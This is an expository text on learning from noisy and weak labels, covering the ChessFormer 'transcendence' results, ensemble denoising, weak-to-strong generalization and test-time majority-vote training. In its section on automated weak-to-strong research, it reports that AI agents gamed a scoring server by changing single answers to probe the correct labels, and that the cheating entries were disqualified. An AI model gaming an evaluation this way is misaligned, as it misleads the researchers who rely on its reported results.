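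Deliberate errors are even more harmful than random ones. Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed in 1987 that for most families of rules, if an adversary controls 5% of the examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate of 5% or less. If the errors are random, that guarantee is possible even when 40% of the labels are wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the correct label only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They gave the network 20 unreliable labels for each correct one and made some wrong digits more common than others. The network did about as well as it did when the unreliable labels were purely random, until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one.

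Goldberg's results show how much systematic error can remain after a model has removed the inconsistency. The average formula reached a correlation of 0.31, but a weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. The psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and a formula that copies their weights makes the same error in every case.

Fujimura and colleagues compared random and systematic label errors on the same task. They used 9,000 artificial time series, each of which followed one of ten shapes, such as a straight line or a bell curve. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, classified the shape of each series from a plot. Its answers served as *pseudo-labels*, training labels produced by a model instead of a person or a checker. Fujimura and colleagues then trained a second model on these labels, and trained others on the correct labels with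 varying numbers of random mistakes added.

| Training labels | Share of labels correct | Accuracy on new series |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 99.9% |
| Correct labels with random mistakes | 80% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 81.7% | 93.1% |
| Correct labels with random mistakes | 40% | 47.2% |

The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did much better than GPT-4o, which got 80.2% of the new series right. But that model still got about 7% wrong, while the model trained on labels with a similar number of random mistakes got only 0.5% wrong. Almost all of the extra error must therefore come from which series GPT-4o mislabeled.

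In the last row, training fell far short of what the theory allows, because this method didn't reliably extract the information in the labels. When 40% of the labels are correct and the mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong shapes, the correct label is six times as common as any wrong one. A vote among enough similar series would almost always be right, yet the trained models averaged only 47.2%, with large differences between runs.

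GPT-4o's mistakes on cubic curves show both outcomes. It called some of these curves concave, convex or bell-shaped, but it labeled most of the similar-looking curves correctly, so the second model could still learn the right answer. GPT-4o called most of another group of similar-looking cubic curves sigmoid (S-shaped), and the second model learned to do the same. More labels from GPT-4o wouldn't fix this, but correct labels for enough of those curves could.

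## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

In a recorded chess game, each position is labeled with the move someone played in it. When the players are weak, many of these labels are wrong. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on such games, and two of them played better than anyone in their training data.

### Three models and three cutoffs

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website, and date from January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each only on games between players rated below the number in its name. A rating of 1500 is roughly the average. Each model is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters. It takes a game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It is not given the board,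 the rules or the players' ratings.

Ratings predict how two players will score against each other. A player rated 200 above their opponent should get about 76% of the points in their games, and one rated 450 above should get about 93%. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess engine with adjustable strength. They first rated three of its levels by having them play on Lichess against the Maia bots, neural networks that imitate human players of a given strength. The levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

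The results depend on *temperature*, the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each character with the probability it has learned. Near zero, it always picks the most probable one. At 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 played at a rating of roughly 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 at around 1500, but at a temperature of 1 neither beat its cutoff. ChessFormer 1500 played at about the level of the players it had learned from.

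Even the weakest Stockfish level was stronger than the models, so these ratings come mostly from lost games. Stockfish's own ratings are also uncertain by about 50 points. These limitations hardly matter for a lead of 450 points over the cutoff, but they matter more for ChessFormer 1300, which gained only about 200.

Zhang and Malach (2024) say in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same work, that the idea came from an earlier model. That model, the first of the Maia bots, learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

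### Large gains in a few positions

Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each of the model's turns, about 38 per game, they also sampled 100 moves from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Picks Stockfish's best move | Picks one of its top five |
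|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature gains about 2 percentage points per move on average, but it makes little difference in many positions and adds more than 5 points in a few. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every reply but one loses a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model's probability concentrates on the one that doesn't.

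Weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then lose the game with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can raise a player's rating by hundreds of points. Even at the lowest temperature, the model plays something other than Stockfish's top move 70% of the time. Its strength seems to come more from avoiding terrible moves than from finding the best ones.

### Why copying alone can't beat the best source

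Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy of the players could not have done this. Let x be a position, y a move, and r(x,y) the value of playing y in x. Source i plays y with probability fᵢ(y|x). The score of any player or model f is

R(f) = average over x of Σ f(y|x) r(x,y)

where the sum runs over all the moves. A model shows *transcendence* if its score is higher than the highest of R(f₁), ..., R(fₖ), the scores of its k sources.

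Suppose each source is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. With unlimited data, the training score is best when the model's probabilities equal the average of the sources' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

R multiplies probabilities by fixed values and adds up the results, so the score of an average is the average of the scores:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

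Sampling from this model is like picking one of the players it learned from at random before every move and making the move that player would make. It scores exactly as well as those players do on average, and it can match the best of them only if they are all equally good.

Unequal weights don't change this as long as they are fixed. If one player supplies half the moves and 50 others supply 1% each, the result is still a weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest score.

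The proof covers single moves scored on a fixed set of positions, but in a game each move affects which positions come next. Suppose one player always survives the opening but loses every endgame, and another always loses in the opening but would win any endgame. Neither ever wins, but a player that copies one of them at random in each phase wins a quarter of its games. So the proof doesn't strictly rule out a gain over whole games at a temperature of 1, although the experiment didn't find one.

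### How a low temperature works as a vote

The proof applies only if the model samples from the probabilities it has copied. A temperature of τ changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling, which makes large ones larger and small ones smaller. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1.

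Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. In another position, players also find the best move 40% of the time, but they make the same blunder 45% of the time and play each of five other bad moves 3% of the time. The table shows how often the model finds the best move.

| Temperature | Errors spread over six moves | One blunder gets 45% |
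|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 24% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

In the first position, picking the most common move raises accuracy from 40% to 100%. In the second position, lowering the temperature helps a little at first by removing the rare errors, but lowering it further makes the model mostly play the shared blunder.

The vote also counts moves that are nobody's first choice. Suppose one player plays the best move 45% of the time and a bad move 55% of the time, and a second player does the same with a different bad move. If each could vote only for their favourite, the best move would get no votes. Averaging their probabilities gives the best move 45% and each bad move 27.5%, so the model picks the best move. Zhang and Malach use a similar example to explain the effect.

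Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform even a single source if that source's mistakes are purely random. Goldberg's formulas improved on most of the clinicians in the same way. ChessFormer's gain could therefore come from combining different players or from removing each player's own random mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

In another case, each player knows one kind of position and guesses at random in the rest. Suppose ten players have each mastered a different tenth of all positions, and every position has 20 legal moves. The best move always gets 10% of the probability from the player who knows it and 4.5% from the nine who guess, or 14.5% in total. Every other move gets 4.5%. Each player alone finds the best move 14.5% of the time, but the model's top choice is always right. This works only because players who don't know the best move guess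 at random.

ChessFormer differs from this theory in two ways. First, it writes moves one character at a time, so near zero temperature it chooses the most probable next character, not the most probable move. In chess notation, knight moves start with "N" and queen moves with "Q". If the best move in the first position is a queen move and all six bad ones are knight moves, "N" has a 60% probability, so the model plays a bad knight move.

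The other difference is that most positions have no votes to count, because almost every game is unique after about move 15. The model has to combine moves from positions that it represents in a similar way, as the nearest-neighbour method does for similar emails. Zhang and colleagues mapped its internal states and found that positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together. A better argument is that the model could not play at a rating of 1450 if it could only look up positions it had seen.

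They also tested language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia articles and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. But they didn't compare these answers with those of the people who wrote the training text, so the test doesn't show that the models beat their sources.

### Why ChessFormer 1500 didn't improve

Zhang and colleagues think the games of players below 1500 lack diversity. In their view, a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between 1500- and 2000-rated players isn't just random mistakes.

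To test this, they took a million games from each dataset and measured the entropy of the moves played in common positions, divided by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. This ratio is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. As they had predicted, the average was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500.

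This is weak support. Entropy also falls when players get better, because more of them agree on the right move. Entropy doesn't measure whether players share the mistakes that remain. The test also covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, mostly openings and endgames, while many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame.

Another possible explanation is that these models can't play much better than 1500, whatever they learn from. All three were the same size and ended up near that rating. Zhang and colleagues built on code by Karvonen, whose *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) describes a 50-million-parameter model that also learned from game text alone. That model reached 1300 after a day of training and 1500 after a few more days.

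More recent matches make this less likely. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tested a larger chess model against several others, playing 200 games against each. It beat ChessFormer 1500 by 363 rating points but beat Karvonen's Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters and text format as ChessFormer 1500, by only 166. Chess-GPT therefore seems to be about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, so neither size nor format can explain ChessFormer 1500's weaker play. Badanin attributes its poor result to its training games.

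Too little training could also be part of the reason. Each ChessFormer trained for only 6 to 12 hours, on one of the fastest chips then available. But the first Maia bot, a different type of network, also reached about 1500 from games by much weaker players. This suggests that such players would play at roughly 1500 without their random mistakes.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that weak players also share mistakes. They studied Maia-2, a model that predicts what a human with a given rating would play. They collected more than a million positions in which the model's most probable move is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings. They define a blunder as a move that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

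If Maia-2 predicts human play correctly, a vote among weak players in these positions would choose the blunder. A 1000-rated player is therefore not just a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added. For ratings from 1400 to 1599, Maia-2's top choice was still wrong in about 38% of the positions tested. But Jiao and colleagues selected positions with shared blunders, so their results don't show how common such blunders are overall.

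They also retrained Maia-2's final layer alone, using the best moves as labels. In the lowest rating band, this raised its accuracy in these positions from 14% to 83%. The network therefore already contained most of what it needed to find the best move. It blundered because it was predicting what a weak player would do, so lowering the temperature would only have made the blunder more likely.

### Is it just an ensemble?

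Some early readers objected that "transcendence" is a grand name for an ordinary ensemble effect, and that it would apply equally to Galton's crowd guessing the weight of an ox. They added that the experiment is a poor model of how AI could surpass human experts, since the benefit had already disappeared at a rating of 1500.

The objection is right about the mechanism, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote. Their result still adds to Galton's, because the voting happens inside a single model and extends to positions that no voter has seen. The effect only removes errors, and they say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts or reason in new ways.

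Badanin's report suggests that imitation may help little when the source is very strong. He continued training a chess model on the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The model's accuracy at predicting Nakamura's moves in other games rose from 54.1% to 57.2%, but its rating fell from about 1890 to 1850. This is probably because a grandmaster's move often depends on calculating many moves ahead, and a network that imitates the move without doing the calculation may not be able to follow it up.

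### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues distinguished three ways to outperform every source, including voting, and tested each one on invented facts. They took the structure of a real database and replaced the names with fictional ones, which gave about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, such as who governs a place. They then generated short texts about these entities from simulated sources, each with its own mixture of true and false beliefs. Because the facts were fictional, a language model could learn them only from these texts.

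*Denoising* is the kind of voting ChessFormer does. It requires sources that all cover the same things and whose errors are independent enough to cancel. With 100 sources that each had 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source, as expected from the proof.

*Selection* requires sources to write more about the subjects they know best. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 20% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor answers 20% of legal questions and 90% of medical ones correctly. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 55%. If each writes half of the texts on every subject, a perfect copy also scores 55%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the legal texts and the doctor writes 80% of the medical texts, a perfect copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% in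 either subject, so it beats both sources on the test at a temperature of 1, without any voting.

The linearity proof doesn't apply here because it assumes the same weights for every question. Let g(a|x) and g(b|x) be the probabilities that source a or b wrote the answer to question x, and let r(a,x) and r(b,x) be how well each answers it. On question x, the copy scores

g(a|x) r(a,x) + g(b|x) r(b,x)

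Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the copy's lead over source a is g(b|x) × [r(b,x) − r(a,x)]. To beat a, this lead has to be positive on average, so b must write often enough where b is better. The same must hold with a and b swapped. Adding the two requirements gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues prove:

average over x of [r(a,x) − r(b,x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

A source must tend to write more where it is better, though that alone is not enough. If a is better at everything and writes more about everything, the average is positive, but the copy still does worse than a.

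Each source in the experiment knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, grouped by topic. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it rose the more the sources kept to the topics they knew. Selection can also correct shared mistakes, which a plain vote can't. If nine people share a misconception about a law and one lawyer knows better, the correct answer still wins as long as the lawyer writes more about that law than the other nine combined.

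Some selection may happen in chess too. ChessFormer takes all the earlier moves in a game as input, and good moves are more likely to come from stronger players. When the game so far looks well played, its predictions may therefore be closer to the moves those players would make. Maia-2 lets the user select stronger play explicitly by entering a higher rating.

If the data record who gave each label, a model can also learn how reliable each person is. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and estimates each person's share of guesses during training. On three datasets with labelers of varying skill, it beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, by an average of 2.9 points. The method is closer to denoising than to selection, because it assigns each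 person one level of skill for all questions. It also models mistakes as random guesses, so errors that people share could still skew its results.

*Generalisation* covers questions that no single source can answer. One source may give the city where someone died, and another may give the name of whoever governs that city. The model has to combine the two facts to work out who governs the place where that person died. Averaging the sources' answers wouldn't work, because no source ever gave the right one. Combining the facts doesn't create information, since the two facts in the data already determine the answer.

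This was much harder than denoising or selection. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that individual sources knew, to teach it how such questions work. It got nearly all single facts right, but only 34% of the two-step questions that no source could answer, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%.

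They explain that a model would learn to combine facts because this can be simpler than memorising the combinations. Memorising 80,000 two-step facts takes 80,000 entries, while storing all the single facts takes about 54,500, plus a fixed number for the rule that links them. If that number is small, a learner that always chose the simplest description would learn the rule and answer every question. The actual score was 34%, so real training follows this preference only partly.

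The score rose to more than 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step before its answer. It first names the city and then the person who governs it. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, since at least one source knew each fact.

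## A strong model trained by a weaker one

ChessFormer began with random settings and learned everything from its games. Most language models go through two stages instead. In *pre-training*, they learn to predict a huge amount of text, and in *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage, they learn one task from labeled examples. A pre-trained model can outperform its teacher even if one weak teacher supplied all of those labels. ("Weak" here just means less capable, not the strict sense from boosting.)

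### GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could train models more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed to test, they let a small model play the part of the people:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher labeled new examples, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
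3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and a model trained on correct labels scores 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. With only one teacher, the average source, the best source and the vote are all the same, so the measure shows where the student falls between the teacher and the model trained on correct labels.

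The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pre-training as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, ethics and common sense, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a person preferred.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
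|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The strong students beat their weaker teachers in almost every combination, but most performed well below the same models trained on correct labels. The poor result on reward modeling matters because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

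A different remedy helped on each task. On the yes/no questions, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training score that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. This raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but slightly hurt smaller students. On the chess puzzles, training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, improved results. On reward modeling, extra pre-training on the chatbot conversations, without the preference labels, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 points.

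Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. On the yes/no questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15% of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

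### Results from 2026

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train the student only on the teacher's most reliable answers. To select these, they first train a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the teacher's internal signals. This network learns from a related dataset with correct labels, so the method uses some outside information. In one test, the teacher had 1 billion parameters and scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions, while the student had 13 billion parameters.

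| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Share recovered, measured from the teacher | Share recovered, measured from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen answers from the teacher | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| The teacher's most reliable answers | 80.9% | 99% | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The third column uses Burns and colleagues' formula, and the last gives the measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues report. The student was already 30.7 points better than the teacher before it saw any labels, so a score of 83% on the older measure can mean it learned almost nothing from the teacher. Some of the 2023 results may have the same problem, since Burns and colleagues found that, on many tasks, five correct examples in a prompt were about as useful to their largest models as full fine-tuning.

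Across eight pairs of models, training on the most reliable answers did about as well as training on correct labels in five cases and significantly better in one. With one of the teachers, 98% of the selected answers were correct, so the students had few mistakes to overcome. The method also worked on competition mathematics, where the teacher solved only 4.3% of the problems. The student's score rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% when it was trained on correct labels. The method worked less well when the small network had learned from one kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions, and had to judge answers to another, such as chess puzzles.

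In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The 97% probably overstates how good the method is. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels, which gave them outside information about the test answers. Some agents exploited this by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but even honest trial and error tends to select methods that happen to suit one test.

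Results on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results in coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could be chance. That method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of input, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for human labelers, and combines this estimate with the student's first guess. Wen and colleagues think it failed because Sonnet 4's first guesses were too uncertain to correct many labels.

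*Allspark* (2026) describes several other recent methods that compare the weak model before and after its own training and transfer the change to the strong model, rather than using the weak model's answers as labels. One of them, from *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), uses the change to adjust reinforcement learning in which a checker grades the strong model's answers, so the strong model again receives information from outside the weak model.

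### Why the student can beat its teacher

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains why a student can outperform its teacher when the answers are numbers, even though fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher.

Suppose a teacher estimates the prices of two small houses and two large ones. The true price depends only on size, but the teacher's estimates also depend on the colour of the front door. Because of its pre-training, the student can use only size, so it has to give both small houses one price and both large houses another. The prices that best fit the teacher's estimates are the averages for each size, €110,000 for the small houses and €210,000 for the large ones.

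| House | True price | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, blue door | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Small, red door | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Large, blue door | 200 | 190 | 210 |
| Large, red door | 200 | 230 | 210 |

The teacher's errors are −10, 30, −10 and 30, so its average squared error is 500. The student is always 10 too high, so its average squared error is 100. The two differ by 20 on every house, so their average squared disagreement is 400, which equals the difference between their average squared errors (500 − 100).

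This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Picture every possible set of predictions as a point in space, with the distance between two points showing how much the predictions differ. The predictions that the student can produce form a flat tabletop. The truth is a point on the table, and the teacher is a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the table closest to the teacher, which is directly below it. The line from the teacher down to the student meets the table at a right angle, so the teacher, the student and the truth form a right triangle. Its longest side runs from the teacher to the truth. Therefore

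teacher's squared error = student's squared error + squared disagreement

Let g be the teacher's prediction, s the student's and f the truth. Then g − f = (g − s) + (s − f). Squaring and averaging gives the two terms on the right, plus twice the average of (g − s)(s − f). That average is zero because otherwise moving s slightly towards or away from f would bring it closer to g, and s is already as close as it can get. In the example, g − s is −20 for one house of each size and +20 for the other, while s − f is the same for both, so the products cancel.

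The identity requires the student's possible predictions to form a *linear subspace*, a set that contains all sums and multiples of its members. They do when training adjusts only the weights in the network's last layer. Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version for any *convex* set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. The student then improves on the teacher by at least the squared disagreement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with different measures of error and disagreement.

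The gain depends on the student being unable to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A student that could also use door colour would copy the teacher exactly, and both the disagreement and the gain would be zero. Burns and colleagues likewise note that in their own experiments, plain fine-tuning with unlimited data should produce a perfect copy of the teacher, so the gain comes partly from stopping training long before that point.

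The student's limits do harm when the truth is off the table. Suppose red doors really do add value, and the true prices are 80, 120, 180 and 220. The teacher's estimates are now all exactly 10 too high, with a squared error of 100. The student still learns 110 and 210 from them, because the labels haven't changed, but its squared error is now 500. The disagreement is 400 as before, but this time it measures a loss. Li and Cai give the general rule for a student of this kind:

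gain = squared teacher error that the student can't reproduce − squared part of the truth that the student can't represent

In the first case this is 400 − 0, and in the second it is 0 − 400.

### What the student's earlier training adds

The student can't learn from the teacher's labels alone that door colour is irrelevant. It has to learn that from another source, such as pre-training on other data about houses, so the data processing inequality doesn't limit the student to the information in the labels.

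Charikar and colleagues compare a strong model learning from a weaker one to a speaker of several languages learning Italian. Someone who already knows French and Spanish can learn from a few imperfect lessons that would confuse someone who knows only English.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much pre-training matters by using hundreds of snapshots of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved during pre-training, as students. Only students from later snapshots beat their teachers, and the change was fairly abrupt. In their mathematical model, a student with random starting weights learns nothing useful even from correct labels, because it starts too far from the truth for the training signal to stand out from the noise. Pre-training moves the starting point closer, and training on the weak labels then moves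 the student further towards the truth until the teacher's consistent bias stops it.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Qwen models, whose pre-training had prepared them well for mathematics and science, learned from weak supervision in those subjects but not on graph problems. Llama models failed to learn from it in any of the three areas.

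Pre-training isn't always necessary. Goldberg's formulas had none and still beat most of the clinicians they copied. They benefited instead from being restricted to weighted sums.

Burns and colleagues also found that weak labels can make a student's existing knowledge easier to extract. They fitted a simple formula to the original model's internal signals, using correct labels, and it was right on 72% of questions. After the model was fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, the same kind of formula reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.

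These experiments are easier than the problem they stand for. The pre-training text came from people who could already do most of the tasks, so the student had probably seen similar questions answered well. A model with abilities beyond any person's couldn't have learned them from human answers, and Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to bring out. Such a model would also have had much more practice at predicting human mistakes than these students had at predicting a small model's mistakes. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach a newer network already trained on unlabeled images, and the student clearly beat its teacher.

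### Choosing among several teachers

Li and Cai show that when a student has several teachers, trusting the most accurate one can be a serious mistake, because a teacher's value depends on which of its errors the student can reproduce.

Suppose the true price again depends only on size, the only feature the student can use, and every combination of size, door colour and side of the street is equally common. Anna prices every house 1 too high, then adds 10 for a red door and subtracts 10 for a blue one. Her average squared error is 1 + 100 = 101. Bruno prices large houses 3 too high and small ones 3 too low, then adds 1 on the north side of the street and subtracts 1 on the south side. His average squared error is 9 + 1 = 10.

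Bruno is much more accurate, but Anna is the better teacher. A student trained on her prices ignores the door colours and has a squared error of 1, while a student trained on Bruno's prices copies his mistakes about size and has a squared error of 9.

The same problem affects averages. Anna's and Bruno's errors are uncorrelated, so the standard way to combine their answers is to weight each person in inverse proportion to squared error, which gives Anna 9% and Bruno 91%. A student trained on that mixture has a squared error of about 7.5, compared with 0.9 when Anna gets 90% and Bruno 10%. Li and Cai prove that the standard weights can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

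It is still unclear how often this happens with real teachers. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors pointed in no particular direction, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

### The same labels, opposite results

Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to determine in advance whether training on a teacher's labels will help or hurt.

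In the example, each input is the result of three fair coin tosses, u, z and v, each +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Two teachers predict a number by adding up the tosses with different weights. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns everything in a teacher's formula except the v term. There are two possible truths.

| | Weight on u | Weight on z | Weight on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
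| Teacher 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth in world A | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Truth in world B | −½ | 0 | −1 |

Because the coins are independent, the average squared difference between two formulas is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. For teacher 1 and its student, this gives:

| | Teacher 1's squared error | Student's squared error | Result of training |
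|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | Loss of 1 |
| World B | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 | Gain of 3 |

The student always drops the teacher's use of v, a use that was right in world A and wrong in world B. For teacher 2, the results are reversed. The inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, so no analysis of them can show which world is real.

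The best mixture of teachers also depends on the world. In world A, it is 5/8 of teacher 1 and 3/8 of teacher 2, which gives a student with weights of ½ on u and 1 on z and a squared error of 2. In world B, the shares are reversed. Equal shares give a squared error of 2.25 in both worlds. Without correct labels, no method of choosing the shares can guarantee a lower expected error in both.

Each teacher's answer is the truth plus that teacher's error. Subtracting one teacher's answer from another's cancels the truth and leaves the difference between their errors. With enough unlabeled inputs, we can work out exactly how each teacher's error differs from the average error. But adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every teacher's error leaves all the answers the same, so we can't work out the average error, which is the group's common error, from the answers alone.

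Likewise, the guesses would have been the same if the jar held 280 beans instead of 200 and the thick glass had no effect.

The teachers' common error affects the choice of weights because one teacher may lean in the direction that corrects it. Averaging the two teachers gives u a weight of zero. In world A the right weight is ½, so favoring teacher 1 helps, while in world B favoring teacher 2 helps. Dawid and Skene's method can rank labelers without an answer key only because it assumes that their mistakes are independent.

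If we know that the student can represent the truth, the gain equals the squared disagreement, which we can measure without correct labels. But we may still not know the best mixture. Suppose the truth is either ½u or −½u. Any given mixture produces the same gain in both cases, but the best shares are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

### What a few correct labels buy

In the coin example, one reliable correct label is enough to tell world A from world B. If all three coins land heads, the right answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B.

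Usually there are more than two possibilities, but the missing information is still limited. To choose the best mixture of m teachers, we need to estimate at most m − 1 numbers, however large the student is. With unlimited unlabeled inputs and n correct labels drawn at random, Li and Cai's method leaves an expected extra squared error of at most

v²(m − 1)/n

Here v² is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. With five teachers and 400 correct labels, the limit on how much worse the chosen mixture does than the best possible one is v²/100. This limit doesn't cover errors the student would still make with the best mixture.

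The number of labels needed to decide whether to train the student at all depends on how large the gain or loss is. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many labels. A small random sample may also contain no rare kinds of input, and so provide no information about the teachers' mistakes on them.

Like Li and Cai's proof about baselines, these results assume squared error and a linear student, so they don't directly cover full fine-tuning of a language model. Under those assumptions, Li and Cai also find that weak teachers help most when correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the true rule and some mixture of the teachers approximates that rule well. With enough correct labels, training the student directly on them works better.

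## Training a language model on its own majority vote

In weak-to-strong training, the labels come from a second model. A language model can also train on the answer it gives most often to each question. No person, checker or other model then provides information about which answers are right, so this is one of the closest cases in machine learning to improving without new information.

### Vote, reward, repeat

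Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model practises on the questions of a test, without seeing the answers, and then takes the test. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
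3. The program picks 32 of the attempts and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

The next round starts from the updated model, so the votes change as the model does. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, and 10 through MATH-500, which has 500 questions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly on a single attempt.

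| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition questions) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
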